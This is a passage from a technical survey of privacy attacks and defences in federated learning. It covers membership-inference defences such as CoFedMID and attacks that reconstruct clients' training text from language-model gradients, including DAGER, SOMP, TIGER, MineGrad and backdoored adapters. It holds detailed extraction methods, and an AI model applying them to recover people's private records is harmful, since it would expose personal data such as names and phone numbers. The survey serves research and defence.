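A larger data set protects a client against some attacks more than others. In the nationwide income data, attribute inference worked best on the clients with the fewest records, but FedMIA stayed about as strong when Zhu, Li and colleagues increased each client's data from 500 to 5,000 photos.

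## 2021 to 2026: defences that change how clients train or what they share

Attacks that follow a client over many rounds rely on small, steady signs that its model has fitted a particular record. Differential privacy hides those signs with noise, but the noise usually reduces accuracy too much for small federations. Since 2021 researchers have tried to weaken the signs with less loss of accuracy, by altering the training data, the training itself or what the client sends. These methods have no proven limit on what leaks. The evidence for them is that particular attacks did badly, so its strength depends on how well the researchers ran those attacks.

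### Disguising the training data

*Digestive neural networks* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives each client a private network that turns every training image into a different image of the same size. The client trains the shared network only on the altered images and never sends the private one. An attacker who rebuilds a training image from the update should get only the altered version.

The two networks train in turns. While the shared network stays fixed, the client adjusts the private one to minimise

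L + max(α − D, 0)

where L is the classification loss, D the distance between the original and the altered image, and α a target distance. If α is 0.1 and D is 0.04, the penalty is 0.06. Once D reaches 0.1 the penalty disappears, and the private network only has to make the images easy to classify.

Lee and colleagues tested this against the attack by Nasr and colleagues, using CIFAR-100 and three clients. The attack's success rate was 98.7% without a defence and below 10% in 23 of 36 settings with the private networks.

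These figures don't establish that the defence protects membership. The attack answers yes or no, so guessing should be right about half the time, and very heavy noise in the same experiment did reduce the attack's accuracy to 49.4%. If the score is accuracy, an attack that is wrong more than 90% of the time reveals a lot about membership, because the attacker can reverse every answer. The score may instead count only the members that the attack found, but then an attack that calls almost every photo a member could also reach 98.7%.

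Their reconstruction test is easier to interpret but weak, because the attack barely worked even without the defence. A classifier recognised 19% of the images rebuilt from undefended CIFAR-10 gradients and 4% to 17% of those rebuilt with the defence in place. Random guessing would score 10%.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Fortifying Federated Learning against Membership Inference Attacks via Client-level Input Perturbation*, also have clients alter their inputs. These defences protect clients only as long as the attacker can't imitate the alteration. Wu and colleagues' inversion network defeated pruning and mild noise by imitating them.

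### Making the model less sure of its training records

Other defences try to keep the client's model from behaving differently on its training records than on new ones. The original form of MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels. RelaxLoss keeps the loss on training records high. HAMP trains on soft labels, which assign some probability to the incorrect classes instead of all of it to the correct one, and penalises confident predictions.

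In *United We Defend*, Bai and colleagues tested all three defences on CIFAR-100 photos, with two of ten clients using the defence. HAMP lowered the AUC of FedMIA's cosine version, which compares a client's updates with those of the other clients, from 0.82 to 0.62. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raised the share of members the attack found from 12.4% to 21.1%. MixUp lowered the AUC to 0.65 and raised the share of members found at that false-positive rate to 16.7%. Both defences therefore reduced the attack's average performance but exposed more members to an attacker who makes very few false accusations. Carlini and colleagues had warned that an average would hide this kind of harm.

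#### Dropping records that look targeted

Poisoning attacks need a different defence. The attacker spoils the global model on a chosen record, then checks whether some client's training repairs it. A client that holds the record can notice the tampering, because the global model suddenly does badly on one of its examples. In *LoDen* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), every client looks for such records and leaves them out of its training. Nobody then repairs the damage, so the attacker sees much the same behaviour as if no client held the record.

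The LoDen paper compares its defence on four data sets with six methods that servers use to filter out suspicious updates, and reports that LoDen reduced the attack's success in most cases. Because the clients do the checking, LoDen should also work under secure aggregation, unlike the server-side filters.

This defence does not protect against an attacker who only observes, since there is no tampering to detect. An attacker could also exploit it by tampering with the model's behaviour on many records, which might cause clients to discard useful data. The loss would be worst for rare diseases, because a hospital has few examples of them.

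### Sending signs or a fraction of the update

Clients can send only the sign of each entry in their gradients, and the server then uses the majority sign for each entry. If three hospitals have gradients of 0.30, −0.10 and 0.10 for a parameter, the server receives two pluses and a minus and treats the gradient as positive. Bai and colleagues report in their survey that Jiacheng Li and colleagues, who proposed the cosine test, found that this defence was effective and reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

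A rough calculation makes that result surprising. If the entries of an update follow a bell curve, replacing them with their signs preserves about 80% of the cosine between the update and a record's gradient. In the earlier example of a client with 5,000 records, the cosine would fall from 0.014 to 0.011, still about ten times the chance level for a million parameters. Real gradients often have a few large entries and many tiny ones, so the cosine may fall much further, but then the protection depends on the network and would have to be measured for each one. Wu and colleagues also rebuilt images from signs alone.

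Clients can also send only the largest entries of their updates. One compression method in the survey exchanges 0.1% of the gradient, and a pruning method keeps fewer than 5% of the model's parameters with about the same accuracy and some protection against membership inference. However, the pruned network may need retraining on the same records, which gives it more chances to memorise them. The survey concludes that partial sharing gives only limited protection, because the model can learn only if clients send the entries that reveal most about their data. Melis and colleagues had already found that sharing 10% of an update barely hid a client's traits.

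*Addressing Membership Inference Attack in Federated Learning with Model Compression* proposes MaPP-FL, in which clients train compressed models while the server keeps a full one. The method is based on a finding that attack success varies with model complexity and is higher for clients with small data sets.

According to the survey, it is even safer for clients to exchange only their models' predictions, which carry much less detail than gradients. But the source inference attack of Hu and colleagues still worked when clients shared only predictions.

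### Personalised training: private layers and small clusters

When clients' data differ a lot, a single global model may suit none of them well, so some federations personalise the model for each client or group of clients. Personalisation can make inference attacks on a client harder or easier, depending on what the server still receives and how many clients share each model.

#### Keeping the upper layers at home

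*Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers* (Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel, 2021) tested a design in which clients share only the lower layers of the network, which pick out general patterns. Each client trains the upper layers on its own data and keeps them. The task was to recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs from phone motion sensors, using two datasets of 24 and 58 people, with each person as a client.

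The attacker was a server that tried to infer users' gender and whether they were overweight. To infer gender, it averaged only the women's models, sent the result to all users and trained a classifier on the updates they returned. With ordinary federated averaging, it inferred gender correctly about 90% of the time on the smaller dataset. Keeping some layers private lowered the accuracy of these attacks by 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the trait.

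In the membership test, the server had to decide whether a person had taken part in training, a broader question than whether the client trained on a particular recording. With private layers, the server's accuracy on the smaller collection was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The design also raised the activity model's accuracy, by 1 point on one dataset and 7 on the other. On the smaller dataset, the model reached 90% accuracy after 12 rounds, compared with 100 rounds for ordinary averaging. Adding random noise to the updates protected users less than the design did and lowered accuracy by 10 and 6 points respectively. Only one noise level was tested, with no ε stated, so the comparison is weak evidence about differential privacy in general.

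Private layers therefore seem useful where clients' data differ, but they defend only partially. The server could still infer gender for most users. Melis and colleagues found that a network's lower layers can group photos by race even when the task is unrelated, and clients still share those layers. A near-random result on 24 people is also weak evidence.

#### Sharing a model with fewer clients

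Clustered training keeps several shared models instead of one. In IFCA, the server sends all of them to every client. Each client picks the model with the lowest loss on its own data and trains it, and the server averages updates only among clients that picked the same model.

In *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025) measured how this affects a minority of clients. They gave 200 clients 250 handwritten digits each, and rotated the images by different angles to split the clients into two groups. They then ran a standard membership attack on each group's model.

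| Minority's share of clients | Attack accuracy on the minority's model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 52% |

When the minority's share was 10%, the attack on the majority's model was right only 51.5% of the time. The minority's model trained on 5,000 images, compared with 45,000 for the majority's, so it could fit its records more closely. A federation that gave patients with a rare condition their own model might diagnose them better but also make them easier to identify.

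Jung and colleagues propose a variant, IFCA-MIR, in which the server attacks each model itself and sends clients the attack's accuracy along with the model. The client then picks the model with the lowest value of

α · loss + β · attack accuracy

where α and β add up to 1. Suppose the minority's model has a loss of 0.4 and an attack accuracy of 0.80, and the majority's has 0.6 and 0.52. A client that sets β to 0.5 gets 0.60 and 0.56, so it moves to the majority. One that sets β to 0.2 gets 0.48 and 0.58 and stays.

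This reduced the number of clients whose model was easier to attack than they had said they would accept. But average attack accuracy on the minority's model rose slightly on all three data sets, for instance from 76.1% to 79.1% on the digits, and that model had less data after the privacy-conscious clients left. Overall model accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

Moving to the larger group also protects a client only against attackers who see the averaged model, because the server receives the client's own model whichever group it joins. IFCA-MIR relies on the server to report the risks honestly, though Jung and colleagues suggest that organisations with enough computing power could run the attacks themselves.

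### CoFedMID: defending as a coalition

CoFedMID, which Bai and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, lets a group of clients coordinate their defence, whereas the defences described so far leave each client to protect itself. It suits clients that already trust each other, such as one person's phone and tablet or several hospitals under one administration. A randomly chosen member coordinates the group by sending instructions to the others, without access to their data or models.

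#### Rotating classes and reusing records

In every round, the coordinator gives each member a set of classes, and the member trains only on its records from those classes. The sets overlap as little as possible and change from round to round. On CIFAR-100, each member starts with 50 of the 100 classes and ends with 20 after 100 rounds. Members train on most of their records about half as often as usual, so their models have less opportunity to memorise those records.

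Leaving out data lowers accuracy, so members add some of it back from round 10 onward. A member sorts its records into ten groups by the model's loss on them, and uses a trial-and-error algorithm to learn which group currently improves the model most. It adds the records in that group to the round's training data, with softer labels. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, the label also gives it 0.7 and divides the remaining 0.3 equally among the other 99 classes.

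#### Noise that cancels in the average

Members also add noise to their models. Each member k starts with a random number δ′ₖ, and the coordinator corrects these numbers so that they cancel when the server averages:

δₖ = δ′ₖ − (wₖ / Σⱼ wⱼ²) · Σⱼ wⱼδ′ⱼ

Here wₖ is member k's weight in the server's average, and the sums run over the coalition.

Suppose a large hospital has a weight of 0.2 and a small one 0.1, and their random numbers are 0.05 and 0.10. The weighted sum of the random numbers is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.02, and the sum of the squared weights is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The corrected values are

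- large hospital: 0.05 − (0.2 / 0.05) × 0.02 = −0.03
- small hospital: 0.10 − (0.1 / 0.05) × 0.02 = 0.06

The two noise terms add 0.2 × (−0.03) + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0 to the server's average. The noise therefore doesn't change the global model, but the server receives two altered client models.

On CIFAR-100, members add the noise to the last 20% of the parameters. The paper describes δₖ as a single number per client, which is consistent with its count of two values per round for the noise settings. If each client does add the same number to all of these parameters, the server can easily remove it. Ordinary training moves some parameters up and others down, so if two million of them have shifted by an average of 0.06, the server can infer that the noise is about 0.06 and subtract it. Drawing a separate number for every parameter would prevent this, and members could generate those numbers from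 a short shared secret, as clients do in secure aggregation.

The weakness may matter little in practice, because rotating the classes provides most of the protection. With five of ten clients in the coalition, rotation alone lowered the AUC of FedMIA's cosine version from 0.82 to 0.51, and that of another attack, SeqMIA, from 0.89 to 0.59. Reusing records recovered about two points of model accuracy but raised SeqMIA's AUC to 0.64, and adding the noise lowered it to 0.59 again.

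#### Seven attacks on CIFAR-100

The main experiment had ten clients whose data followed the same distribution. Two used a defence and eight trained normally. The table gives the AUC of seven attacks that use several training rounds. The two "slope" attacks measure how fast the model's confidence or loss on a record changes, and SeqMIA trains a network on a series of such measurements. The last column gives the change in the global model's accuracy, which was 46% without a defence.

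| Defence | Loss | Cosine | FedMIA, loss | FedMIA, cosine | Confidence slope | Loss slope | SeqMIA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 | – |
| Sparsified updates | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 | −1 |
| Noise on updates | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.90 | +1 |
| DP-SGD | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.81 | −1 |
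| MixUp | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −1 |
| RelaxLoss | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.65 | −1 |
| HAMP | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 | −3 |
| CoFedMID | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | −1 |

Several of the paper's averages don't match its individual figures, so the individual figures are a better guide. For example, HAMP's seven values average 0.60, but the paper reports 0.55.

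Sparsifying the updates or adding a little noise didn't weaken any of the attacks. Both defences were mild, with sparsity rates of 10% and 20%, so stronger versions might still work. DP-SGD held six attacks to 0.54 or less, and matched or slightly beat CoFedMID on five of them. CoFedMID's advantage comes mostly from SeqMIA, which still reached 0.81 against DP-SGD. The DP-SGD noise multipliers were only 0.05 to 0.2, far too low for a meaningful ε, so its results, too, depended on the attacks being weak.

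CoFedMID looks better at low false-positive rates. When attacks could wrongly label only 0.1% of non-members as members, they found at most 3.1% of the members that CoFedMID protected. The simple loss attack found 15.6% against DP-SGD, more than the 10.5% it found with no defence.

The difference in accuracy also grows with the number of defended clients. When all ten used a defence, accuracy fell by 4 points with CoFedMID, 16 with DP-SGD, 14 with HAMP and 21 with MixUp. With very uneven data, defending two clients with CoFedMID reduced the share of members found by FedMIA's cosine version from 76% to 0.2%, though the simple loss attack still found 11.6%. CoFedMID increases local training time by about 40%.

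### When only some clients defend themselves

The individual defences also perform poorly because of what Bai and colleagues identify as a risk of partial defence. A defence usually makes a client's model respond to its training records more as it would to records it has never seen, so they are harder to distinguish from records outside the federation. But the other clients train normally, and the shared model still fits their records closely.

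Suppose the model's loss is typically 0.3 on the target client's records, 0.5 on other clients' records and 1.5 on outside records. The target then adopts a defence that raises the loss on its own records to 1.4. This makes them harder to tell apart from outside records but easier to tell apart from other clients' records. If an attacker knows that a patient was treated at one of ten hospitals in the federation, a loss of 1.4 on the patient's record suggests that it was the hospital with the defence.

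The CIFAR-100 test reflects this situation, since its 10,000 non-members included 9,000 records from the other clients, 8,000 of them from clients without a defence. This could also explain why SeqMIA did so well against DP-SGD. The simpler attacks rely on members having a lower loss or a higher cosine, while a trained network can learn to use a difference in either direction.

For the same reason, an AUC well below 0.5 is a warning and not a success. In one CIFAR-10 test, FedMIA's cosine version scored 0.57 without a defence and 0.38 with CoFedMID. An attacker who accused the records with the lowest scores would have had an AUC of 0.62, and so would have done better against the defended clients. (Another table gives 0.52 for what seems to be the same set-up, so the effect may not be stable.)

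### What a failed attack proves

An attack's results give only a lower bound on how much information leaks, because a different attack, or the same one run differently, might find more. The attacks on CoFedMID used only ten snapshots, one from every tenth round, though a server has all 100. Without a defence, FedMIA's cosine version found 12.4% of members in this test, compared with 68.7% in experiments by Zhu, Li and colleagues, which covered 300 rounds and used the same data set and type of network. The non-members also differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a server that used every round might well do better against CoFedMID too.

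A more convincing test uses attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. Bai and colleagues let the server work out which clients were in the coalition and attack the average of their models, in which the noise cancels. They conclude that CoFedMID remains effective. The AUC figures mostly support this conclusion, with the strongest of the four attacks reaching 0.66. But against a coalition of five, FedMIA's cosine version found 5.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.5% when it attacked the clients one by one. The same attack found only 1.5% when run on the average of undefended clients.

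They also did not test an attacker who knows the class schedule, although the coordinator has all of it. A record can affect its owner's update only in rounds when the owner trains on it, so the server could compare rounds in which a member was assigned the record's class with rounds in which it wasn't. Reused records would make this comparison less clear.

### Whom the coalition has to trust

CoFedMID assumes that the coordinator and all the members are honest. A coordinator that passed its instructions to the server would reveal both the class schedule and everyone's noise. In a coalition of two, either member can work out the other's noise from its own, because the two must cancel. Bai and colleagues warn that members who collude could leave the others with a false sense of security, and they leave poisoning attacks to future work. They tested the method only on images, and it doesn't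 apply directly to training without class labels.

Clients that trust each other this much could take the simpler option of running secure aggregation among themselves, so that the server receives only the sum of their updates. The masks would hide each member's update completely, whereas CoFedMID's noise obscures only part of it, and no single coordinator would know everyone's masks. The sum would still leak information, especially with only two or three clients, so rotating the classes would still help limit what the sum contains.

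## 2022 to 2026: recovering text when language models are fine-tuned

Researchers have tested most reconstruction attacks, and defences such as CoFedMID, on images. Hospitals, banks and law firms also hold large amounts of text, but they seldom train a language model from scratch. They usually fine-tune one, which means taking a model that someone else trained on public text and continuing to train it on their own documents. In federated fine-tuning, each client does this locally and the server averages the results as usual.

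### Why text seemed safer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. Gradient matching, which adjusts random noise until its gradient resembles the client's, works poorly on text because the result may fall between the embeddings of two tokens. The attacker then has to choose one, and the wrong choice may change a drug name or a phone number, whereas a photo with slightly wrong pixels is still recognisable. The attacker also has to put the tokens in the right order, and the number of possible texts grows quickly with sentence length and batch size.

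Melis and colleagues could list the words in a batch by checking which rows of the embedding layer had changed, but they couldn't rebuild the sentences. Even the list is harder to get from models such as GPT-2, which use the same table to look up tokens and to predict the next one, because training on the predictions changes almost every row.

In 2022 two groups used language models to help recover text. FILM, by Samyak Gupta and colleagues, starts from the list of words and searches for a fluent way to arrange them. LAMP, by Mislav Balunović and colleagues, alternates gradient matching with changes that make the text more fluent. LAMP still did poorly on larger batches. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) tested it against GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on sentences from film reviews. They used ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the recovered and original texts share and is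 100 for a perfect match. LAMP scored 82 on a single sentence and 13 on a batch of eight.

### DAGER and the hidden-dimension limit

*DAGER* (2024), by Ivo Petrov and colleagues, describes an attack that exactly recovers whole batches of up to 128 sequences. It uses a yes-or-no test on each candidate token instead of approximate matching. Text is made up of discrete tokens, which hindered earlier attackers but helps here, because the server can try every token in the vocabulary.

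Inside the model, each token has a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden dimension. Let Z be the matrix of these vectors for all T tokens in the batch, with one row per token. An attention layer multiplies Z by a weight matrix W to get Q = ZW. The client's gradient for W is then

∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

This is the relation that reveals the input of a fully connected layer, summed over all the tokens. Every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors, so even without knowing the weights, the server knows that the columns lie in the span of those vectors, the set of all their weighted sums. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition for recovering the whole span. If T is smaller than d and the matrix ∂L/∂Q has full rank, the columns span the same space as the token vectors, so the server can check whether any given token's vector lies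 in it.

Suppose d is 3 and the batch contains two tokens, with vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In every weighted sum of these two, the third number equals the first plus the second. A token with the vector (1, 1, 0) fails the test, because 0 is not 1 + 1, so the server knows that it wasn't in the batch. If the batch also contains a third token, with the vector (0, 0, 1), then every vector of three numbers is a weighted sum of these three, so every token in the vocabulary passes and the test can't rule any out.

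The same happens in a real model once the number of tokens reaches d, provided their vectors point in enough different directions. The smallest GPT-2 has a hidden dimension of 768, which a batch of 48 sentences of 16 tokens reaches. GPT-J's is 4,096, which takes 256 such sentences, so the larger model protects a client's batch less.

Once the attack has found the tokens, it still has to find their order. In models such as GPT-2, which predict text from left to right, a token's vector in the second layer depends only on that token and those before it, so the attack can build a sentence one token at a time and keep the beginnings that pass the same test on the second layer's gradient. In encoder models such as BERT, each vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attack has to test combinations. Some newer encoders don't add word positions to the embeddings, so the first-layer test doesn't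 show where a token stood. Kalikman and colleagues calculate that two sequences of 16 tokens would have about 10³⁵ possible arrangements in such encoders.

### Larger batches and longer local training

Li and Li's attack, SOMP, also assumes an honest-but-curious server that sees one client's gradient. It tolerates more tokens because it uses the span test to help rank candidates and makes the final choice in a later step. An attention layer has several parallel heads, and SOMP scores each token by how well it fits the gradients of several heads. It builds candidate sentences from the best tokens with the help of a language model, then computes the gradient that each candidate would produce. It picks the candidate whose gradient best fits the client's, subtracts that candidate's share, and repeats this with the remainder until it has as many sentences as the batch. Recovery fell more when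 Li and Li removed this last step than when they removed any other part of the method.

The table gives their results on GPT-J, as overlap scores out of 100. IMDB contains long film reviews, cut off at 512 tokens. SST-2 contains short sentences from reviews.

| Texts | Attack | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | DAGER | 58 | 39 | 32 |
| IMDB | SOMP | 89 | 74 | 76 |
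| SST-2 | DAGER | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| SST-2 | SOMP | 100 | 96 | 93 |

DAGER did worse mainly on the long reviews, as expected from the hidden-dimension limit, because 16 reviews can contain up to 8,192 tokens. The scores are supposed to be ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account, but an appendix lists the same IMDB figures as ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs. The reviews SOMP recovered from a batch of eight were mostly right but dropped or repeated some words. SOMP also worked in other languages, scoring 84 in Chinese and 73 in French on a batch of 16 with Qwen3-8B.

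Several local steps gave little protection in Li and Li's tests. GPT-2 clients trained on film reviews in batches of four for several epochs, or passes over the data, and sent only the final update. SOMP's ROUGE-1 score was 99 after two epochs, 95 after ten and 96 after twenty. Du and colleagues had found that attacks on images failed after about four steps on new photos. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. Fine-tuning changes the model so little at each step that the update stays close to a sum of gradients on the model the server sent out. When clients used a tenth of the learning rate, the score rose from about 95 to nearly 100. Li and Li don't state how many reviews the client held, so the result may not apply to a client with thousands.

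### Noisy and rounded gradients

The span test is fragile because a true token's vector lies exactly in the span only if the gradient is exact. Kalikman and colleagues kept the original DAGER attack's first-layer limit of 0.00001 on the distance from the span. When they stored the gradients in a common 16-bit format instead of the usual 32 bits, DAGER recovered nothing.

In the TIGER attack, the server starts from random embeddings and adjusts them until their vectors lie as close as possible to the spans of the first 15 layers. It then replaces each embedding with the closest real token. In left-to-right models, it does this one token at a time. With 16-bit gradients, TIGER's ROUGE-1 score fell only from 99 to 95.

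The next table shows TIGER's ROUGE-1 scores on 16-token sequences when the client added random noise to the gradient of Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model.

| Sequences in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.00001 | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 97 | 94 | 71 |
| 2 | 99 | 90 | 50 | 38 |
| 4 | 99 | 93 | 42 | 28 |
| 8 | 92 | 84 | 28 | 19 |

DAGER scored between 86 and 94 without noise and zero with any of these amounts. Kalikman and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with different amounts of noise and found that its accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01. A client could therefore add ten times the largest amount in the table with little loss of accuracy, but Kalikman and colleagues didn't test TIGER with that much noise. The lowest scores in the table are also weak evidence that an attack recovered the client's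 text. On an encoder model, LAMP scored about 23 on the largest batch with or without noise, so an overlap of that size probably comes from common words.

TIGER was much weaker on encoders. It scored 60 on a batch of 16 short sequences, and the smallest amount of noise reduced this to 22, no better than LAMP. It also assumes that the server knows how many sequences the batch contains and how long each one is. Kalikman and colleagues expect it to fail, as DAGER does, when the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension. None of their batches had more than 256 tokens.

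### Tampered models and small updates

Many clients fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small matrices beside the model's frozen weights. The change to a weight matrix is a product BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. The rank r is typically between 1 and 64. When a client sends only the gradients of A and B, DAGER's token limit drops from the hidden dimension to the rank. At rank 4, even a single 16-token sentence exceeds the limit.

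*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this with a dishonest server that alters both the pretrained model and the LoRA matrices. A language model marks word order by adding a position code to each embedding. The server puts a pair of very large numbers in each position's code, in a different place for each position, and sets the frozen layers to pass the embeddings through unchanged. It then prepares each column of B so that the column's gradient is a weighted sum of all the embeddings, with by far the largest weight on one position. Subtracting the position code, which the server chose, leaves the embedding of the word at that position.

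A layer at rank r can reveal r tokens this way, so four layers at rank 4 are enough for a 16-token sentence. On RoBERTa, an encoder model similar to BERT, the attack recovered sentences of this length almost perfectly from five text datasets. When a batch has more than one sentence, each column gives the average of the embeddings at one position, and the server looks for the tokens whose embeddings best fit that average. The attack found 98% to 100% of the tokens in batches of 8, 60% to 66% in batches of 32 and 42% to 52% in batches of 64. The attack recovers tokens by position, so the server would still have to work out which ones belong to the same sentence.

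Sami and colleagues also tried four defences:

- Secure aggregation failed, because the server sent the other clients LoRA matrices that made their gradients zero. With 25 to 100 clients, it recovered all the tokens of sentences 16 tokens long.
- Pruning 99% of the gradient entries had no effect, since almost all the entries that weren't zero were the ones the attack needed.
- The attack still recovered the text with high accuracy when clients added noise with a standard deviation of up to 1, presumably because the server's large numbers also produce large gradients.
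- Clipping the gradients to 1 stopped the attack.

How well clipping protects clients depends on how they do it. If they scale down the whole gradient, as differential privacy requires, the ratios between its entries stay the same. The server might then use the large numbers it put into the position codes to restore the original scale, but Sami and colleagues did not test this.

The altered model no longer performs its intended task, so a client that checked its performance would notice. Sami and colleagues reply that the attack needs only one round, and that phones train in the background without anyone monitoring them.

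A tampered model can still perform well. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, hide the attack in an adapter, a small trainable module added to a frozen model. The next layer cancels the adapter's output, so the model works as before. Adam, the optimiser most people use for fine-tuning, mixes the gradients of successive steps, so an attacker can't recover any one of them from the final update. The attack avoids this by routing each training text to its own part of the adapter, which then changes only once and has no earlier steps mixed into its update.

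With ten clients and secure aggregation, this attack generally recovered 59% to 79% of the target client's texts, though it recovered 53% in one setting. The copies were almost exact with plain gradient descent, but with AdamW, a variant of Adam, they kept the general meaning and had many wrong words. The dishonest server needs public texts that resemble the client's, and the client has to accept an adapter that the server designed.

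### A participant that attacks the average

All these attacks assume that the attacker is the server, which either sees one client's update or tampers with the training. Other participants get only the average, which combines updates from every client's text and so reaches the hidden-dimension limit much sooner. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) reported the first exact recovery of text from such an average by an honest-but-curious client.

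The attacker begins with the subtraction that Melis and colleagues used, removing its own gradient Gₐ from the average gradient G:

R = (c · G − Gₐ) / (c − 1)

Here c is the number of clients in the round, and the residual R is the average gradient of the other clients. The attacker lists the tokens whose embedding rows changed and builds candidate sentences from them. At each step it prefers tokens that the gradient of the model's output layer suggests came next, and it gives a little weight to fluency.

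It then computes each candidate's gradient and checks whether the residual contains it. If a client trained on the sentence, its gradient should appear there at one consistent scale, for example 1/128 if the residual averages 128 sentences equally. The attacker accepts a candidate only if at least three of its tokens give the same scale and one of them is near the end, which rules out unfinished sentences.

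In the last step, which Shrikanth and colleagues call peeling, the attacker subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences from the residual and searches again. Suppose the gradients of two sentences are (4, 0) and (1, 2), and the residual is their average, (2.5, 1), which points mostly in the direction of the first sentence's gradient. Once the attacker has recovered the first sentence, it can compute (4, 0) and subtract half of it. This leaves (0.5, 1), which points in the same direction as the second sentence's gradient. SOMP also subtracts gradients, but only to choose among candidates it already has, whereas peeling lets the attacker generate new candidates from the cleaner residual.

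In the main test, four other clients each trained Pythia-160M, an open research model with a hidden dimension of 768, on 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens from film reviews. The attacker recovered 51 of the 128 sentences on the first pass. Seven more passes brought the total to 100, and none of the accepted sentences was wrong. The sentences came from the gradient rather than the model's ability to generate plausible text, since the attacker recovered none without the signal from the output layer but still recovered 48 without the fluency score.

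#### How much text the average can contain

The attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. In a side experiment on Pythia-160M, it recovered 123 of 128 sentences from emails of the energy company Enron and 117 of 128 from medical papers. The attack can exceed DAGER's limit because it uses a wider layer of the network, where the number of different tokens matters more than the total, so a batch that repeats common words uses less of the layer's capacity.

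Recovery still falls as the average covers more text. The table collects results from several experiments. The first two rows cover two Pythia models and three data sets, and the others cover Pythia-160M on film reviews. Token counts are the number of sentences times the maximum sentence length, so the true counts may be smaller.

| Sentences from other clients | Maximum length | Tokens, relative to a hidden dimension of 768 | Recovered exactly |
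|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 tokens | 0.3 | 91–100% |
| 64 | 16 tokens | 1.3 | 84–100% |
| 128 | 16 tokens | 2.7 | 78% |
| 512 | 8 tokens | 5.3 | 41–43% |
| 512 | 16 tokens | 10.7 | 8% |

Recovery approached zero in still larger averages, up to 65,536 tokens. How the sentences were divided among clients made little difference. With 512 sentences, the attacker recovered about as many when 64 clients held 8 each as when 4 clients held 128 each. A few hospitals that send an update after every small batch are therefore vulnerable, and the attacker could repeat the attack every round. If each hospital trains on thousands of notes before sending an update, the average covers far too much text for the attack to work.

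Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly in their tests, even below the hidden-dimension limit. This comparison exaggerates the older attacks' weakness. DAGER cannot recover the last token of a sentence when the model learns to predict the next token, so even its best reconstructions count as failures. Shrikanth and colleagues also had to write their own version of SOMP because nobody had published its code. But their attack also scored higher in almost all settings on measures that give credit for partly correct text.

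#### Which models and texts are exposed

The full attack works only on parallel-residual models, such as Pythia and GPT-J, where the attention and MLP parts of each layer process the same input side by side. In the first layer, the MLP's response to a token therefore depends on that token alone, and the attacker can calculate it in advance. In sequential models, such as GPT-2 and Mistral, the MLP receives the output of the attention part, which depends on the rest of the sentence. Across all tests on GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them correct, and it found nothing in averages of 512 sentences. On Mistral-7B it recovered 7 of 32 short sentences.

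The attack also assumes that clients train the whole model. The attacker reads the list of tokens from the embedding layer, which LoRA normally freezes.

The claim of 100% precision, meaning that every accepted sentence is genuine, holds for short texts. In a test on Enron emails with four clients and eight texts each, the attacker recovered every text when the texts had at most 16 to 48 tokens. At 64 tokens, 80% of the accepted texts were correct, and at 96 tokens, 67% were, while the number recovered fell sharply. Clinical notes and letters are often longer than that, so an attacker who recovered one couldn't be sure it was genuine.

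The attacker doesn't learn which client a sentence came from, unless there are only two participants, but the text itself may identify the writer or the patient. The sentences recovered from the Enron emails included names, a home address, phone numbers and a remark about a doctor's appointment. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent the attack, because it leaves the average unchanged. The server also receives that average, so it could run the same attack.

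#### Clipping, noise and the server's optimiser

With clipping, the attacker still recovered 100 of 128 sentences, the same number as without it. This is expected, because clipping only rescales an update and the attack estimates the scale of each sentence. Recovery also stayed the same across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps.

The attack failed when the server used Adam to apply the average to the global model. In the first round, Adam moves every parameter up or down by nearly the same amount, so the global model reveals little more than the sign of each entry in the average. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for Adam might still succeed.

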